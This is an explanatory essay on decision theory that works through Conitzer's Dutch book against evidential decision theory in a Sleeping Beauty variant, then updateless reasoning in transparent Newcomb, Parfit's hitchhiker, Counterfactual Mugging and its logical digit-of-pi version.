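In Dai's game, an agent goes wrong because she can't tell what her output implies about the other input, but Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential decision theorists works on an agent who knows exactly what her output implies.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin, with sides marked Grey and Opposite, decides the color of Tuesday's room. If it lands Grey, the room is grey. If it lands Opposite, the room is white or black, whichever Monday's room was not.

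A bookie offers Beauty two bets. Bet 1, offered on Sunday, costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands Grey. Bet 2, offered every time she wakes in a white or black room, costs $24 and pays $33 if the same coin lands Opposite. The four columns are equally likely, and the figures are her gains in dollars if she accepts every bet.

| | White, Grey | White, Opposite | Black, Opposite | Black, Grey |
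|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | grey | black | white | grey |
| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | no offer | +9 | +9 | no offer |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 is worth ½ × 42 − 20 = $1, so Beauty accepts it under any of the theories. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the last column, and she gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3. The rooms differ only in colour, so under EDT she takes her choice here as proof of what she does in a black room. If the second coin landed Opposite, she accepts bet 2 twice and gains $18. If it landed Grey, she accepts it once and loses $24. Accepting is therefore worth

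⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = $4

and she accepts. She does the same in a black room, and so loses $2 however the coins land. On Sunday, she would have valued the policy of always accepting bet 2 at

½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −$3

The $4 has two parts. Her current bet loses $24 in one of the three remaining columns and wins $9 in each of the other two, an average loss of $2. Her bets in black rooms win $9 in each of two of those columns, which adds an average of $6. But her policy for black rooms also loses $24 in the fourth column, which she has dropped because she is in a white room. She therefore counts the policy's wins but leaves out its only loss, which Conitzer calls a biased selection.

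A CDT agent ignores the black rooms. She values bet 2 at ⅔ × 33 − 24 = −$2 and declines it, which is also the right policy.

Halfers and thirders face the same trap because they agree about the credences. Every column has two awakenings, and each of the three remaining columns has exactly one in a white room, so thirders assign each a credence of 1/3. Halfers get the same result whether they follow their usual rule of eliminating the excluded worlds or treat the present awakening as a random draw from those in the actual world. One way out that Conitzer considers is for a halfer to leave awakenings in grey rooms out of the draw, which would raise her credence in the first column to 1/2. She would then value accepting at −$3 and refuse. But he sees no reason to leave out the grey rooms except that the bookie makes no offer there, and credences should not depend on that.

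Briggs's pairing of EDT with halfing protected agents from the earlier Dutch books. From a CDT thirder's point of view, EDT halfers make two mistakes, because they count too many bets and give too little weight to worlds with several awakenings. These mistakes cancel when awakenings that are alike are also indistinguishable. Awakenings in a white room and a black room are alike, but Beauty can tell them apart, so an EDT agent still counts the extra bet and halfing does not offset it.

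An evidential theorist could deny that a choice in a white room is evidence about choices in black ones. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. He adds that a brain scan might have shown Beauty that the colour of a room has no influence on her decisions. The connection need not be perfect. If accepting in a white room raises the probability that she accepts in a black room by d, then accepting is worth 6d − 2 dollars more than declining, so she takes the Dutch book whenever d is above 1/3.

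Like Hitchcock's bookie, this bookie needs no information that Beauty lacks. She would accept the bets even if he explained his whole plan on Sunday. The same loss can occur without amnesia. Conitzer describes two Beauties, White and Black, who wake in separate rooms when their colours come up and bet from a joint account. If each is sure the other decides as she does, the same figures apply and they lose $2 between them.

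Conitzer thinks this is a serious problem for EDT. An agent avoids the loss if she treats her choice as settling what happens in both rooms but keeps her Sunday probabilities, since she then values always accepting bet 2 at −$3. The loss comes from treating the choice as settling both rooms while using probabilities updated on what she sees in only one.

### Choices that settle which instances exist

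An agent who keeps her original probabilities in this way is called updateless. When she observes something, she looks up what her policy prescribes but doesn't change the probabilities she uses to compare policies. The reason for this seemingly strange treatment of evidence is clearer when the policy itself affects which observations anyone makes.

Imagine five distant rooms with the numbers 1 to 5 on the outside of their doors. A room contains a copy of the agent only if the integer the agent would write on the blackboard inside is within one of the room's number. If her algorithm writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it writes 7, there are no copies. If a copy takes her own existence as given and then considers writing 7, she is considering something that no copy could do.

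The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 in the first on seeing both boxes full. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, and that she takes whatever there is if the second box is empty. Before she looks, a policy of leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is worth

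0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

and a policy of taking it is worth

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Once she sees the million, she gets $1,000,000 if she leaves the $1,000 and $1,001,000 if she takes it. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it, since she already knows what is in the second box and her choice gives her no new evidence about it. FDT recommends leaving it.

With the first policy she sees a full box 99 times in 100, and with the second only once in 100. If the predictor never makes mistakes, only agents who would leave the $1,000 ever see a full box. "She sees the million and takes both" then describes no real person, though it might describe an instance inside the predictor. That possibility revives the simulation argument. If the predictor works by showing one accurate copy a full box, a CDT thirder who expects to leave the $1,000 has a credence of 1/2 in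 being the copy. Provided she cares about the real person's money, leaving it is better by

½ × 999,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,000

An agent who is certain that she is real can't use this argument. She needs the policy reading to justify leaving the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people already accept the policy reading in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. She values her life at $1,000,000, so her expected loss is $10,990 if she is someone who pays and $990,000 if she isn't. Once she reaches the city, paying gains her nothing, so under both CDT and EDT she should keep the money. Many philosophers say she should pay the driver but would themselves take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to how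 the stories are told and to the feeling that cheating a rescuer is wrong.

They also argue that a rational agent should not expect learning something to make her worse off. An EDT agent who couldn't see into the second box would be in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she expects $990,000. Seeing into the box reduces her expected payoff to $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. An FDT agent would gain nothing from one. Causal theorists who evaluate acts and dispositions separately can accept this, but their position implies that rational agents will pay a great deal to avoid information.

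### Paying after a lost toss

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a problem in which the instance who follows the best policy gets nothing for it, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem who leaves the $1,000 and still gets a million from the full box. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, has tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and it asks the agent for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails.

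Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Nesov specifies that the agent had no chance to commit herself, because she heard about the game only when Omega announced the result, and that she will never meet Omega again.

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay, but they differ about earlier commitments. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent would commit to paying if she could do so before Omega scanned her to make its prediction, but not after the scan, even if Omega had not yet revealed how the coin landed. An EDT agent who regards her choice as evidence about the prediction would commit at any time until she learned the result.

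Either agent may change her mind if she thinks she could be a simulation that Omega is using to make its prediction. Suppose that on heads Omega simulates her being asked for the money. One instance of her then hears the request whether the coin lands heads or tails, so her credence in being simulated is 1/2. If she cares about the real person's winnings, a CDT agent values paying at ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100, which is again $4,950.

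A commenter on Nesov's post gave an argument for paying that doesn't rely on simulation. Suppose the coin had landed heads, and Omega had told the agent that it would have given her $10,000 but had foreseen that she would refuse to pay on tails. She would wish she were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, she should want to be that sort of person, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter objected that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because she has already lost the toss.

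A second commenter compared Omega with a friendly neighbour, Bob. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Bob buys one for someone who is out, it loses, and Bob asks for the $100 back. Most people would pay him. But they will see Bob again and may want similar favours from him in future, whereas Omega is never coming back. LessWrong's article on the problem reports a similar effect, citing Yudkowsky: most people say they would pay if Omega is a regular part of their world and often makes such offers.

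In a symmetrical version, paying leaves the agent better off for certain. Omega asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one who always refuses gains nothing. This is good evidence that an agent can profit from taking account of what she would do in cases that don't arise. It is weaker evidence about Nesov's problem, where the agent who pays loses money and never gets it back.

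Schwarz suggests that when choices come one at a time, what someone would do if she could choose the entire plan may not determine what she should do at each point, because she can't in fact choose the entire plan. An updateless theorist would reply that she can, as long as her algorithm computes the plan, so the disagreement is again about what counts as her action.

Another objection is that the agent might instead have met a different being, which a commenter called No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega and asks for nothing. Let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. Paying Omega is then worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so she should pay only if p is below about 0.33. One reply was that once Omega has appeared, its existence is certain and No-mega's is still very unlikely. An updateless agent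 can't use that reply, because it relies on updating. She can say that beings who reward people for paying are as likely as beings who reward them for refusing, so the two cancel out. But then her decision depends on how likely such beings seemed before she met any of them, and she may have no good way to judge that.

The same trade-off arises without predictors. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. After he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only add to her loss, so under standard game theory she should let it go. If she chooses a policy in advance, she may do better by always carrying out her threats, as long as people rarely steal from someone who does. That policy leaves her worse off in the few cases where the threat fails to prevent a theft.

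### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

In September 2009, LessWrong users began to discuss a harder version, in which Omega uses a mathematical fact in place of the coin. Omega looks up a distant digit of π. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays her $10,000 if she would have paid had it been even. Before she calculates the digit, the agent considers odd and even equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. She then calculates the digit and finds that it is even.

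Her earlier uncertainty was logical, because it concerned what follows from definitions she already had. Beauty's uncertainty about the day is indexical, because it concerns which instance she is. If the coin landed tails, "it is Monday" is true of one of her instances and "it is Tuesday" is true of the other, so losing a pound on one day to gain two on the other makes her richer. But if the digit is even, no instance is in a world where it is odd, and the $10,000 would be paid only in a case that contradicts arithmetic. A coin toss is an intermediate case, because nobody receives the money after tails, but a world where the coin landed heads is possible.

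This difference weakens the simulation argument. Omega can show a simulated agent a coin that has landed tails. But if the digit is odd, an accurate copy of her will calculate that it is odd. Omega could make the copy get an even answer only by interfering with its arithmetic, and the copy would then no longer be running her algorithm. An agent who trusts her own calculation therefore has little reason to think that she might be the simulation. If she is sure she is real, the value of paying under CDT is −$100.

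The agent also cannot think of herself as having made a bargain with a counterpart who saw the other result, because anyone who can do the calculation finds the same digit. After a coin toss, by contrast, the agent who saw heads and the agent who saw tails would know different things.

The case for paying is stronger if Omega plays many times and uses a different digit each time. About half of the digits will be odd, so an agent who always pays will gain an average of $4,950 per game. If Omega plays only once, she has to decide whether to treat the game as one of a large class of similar games, even though the others never take place.

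She also has to decide which state of ignorance to judge her policy from. With the coin, she can use what she believed before she saw it. With the digit, using what she believed before she calculated it means setting aside a piece of mathematics, and it isn't clear how much more she should set aside. If she sets aside too much, she can no longer work out what any policy would lead to. LessWrong's article says that a full statement of updateless decision theory needs a theory of logical uncertainty, and that nobody has properly formalised one. Without one, the advice can depend on incidental details of a program's design. An updateless program that began with a table of the digits of π would not pay Omega, while one that had to calculate them might.
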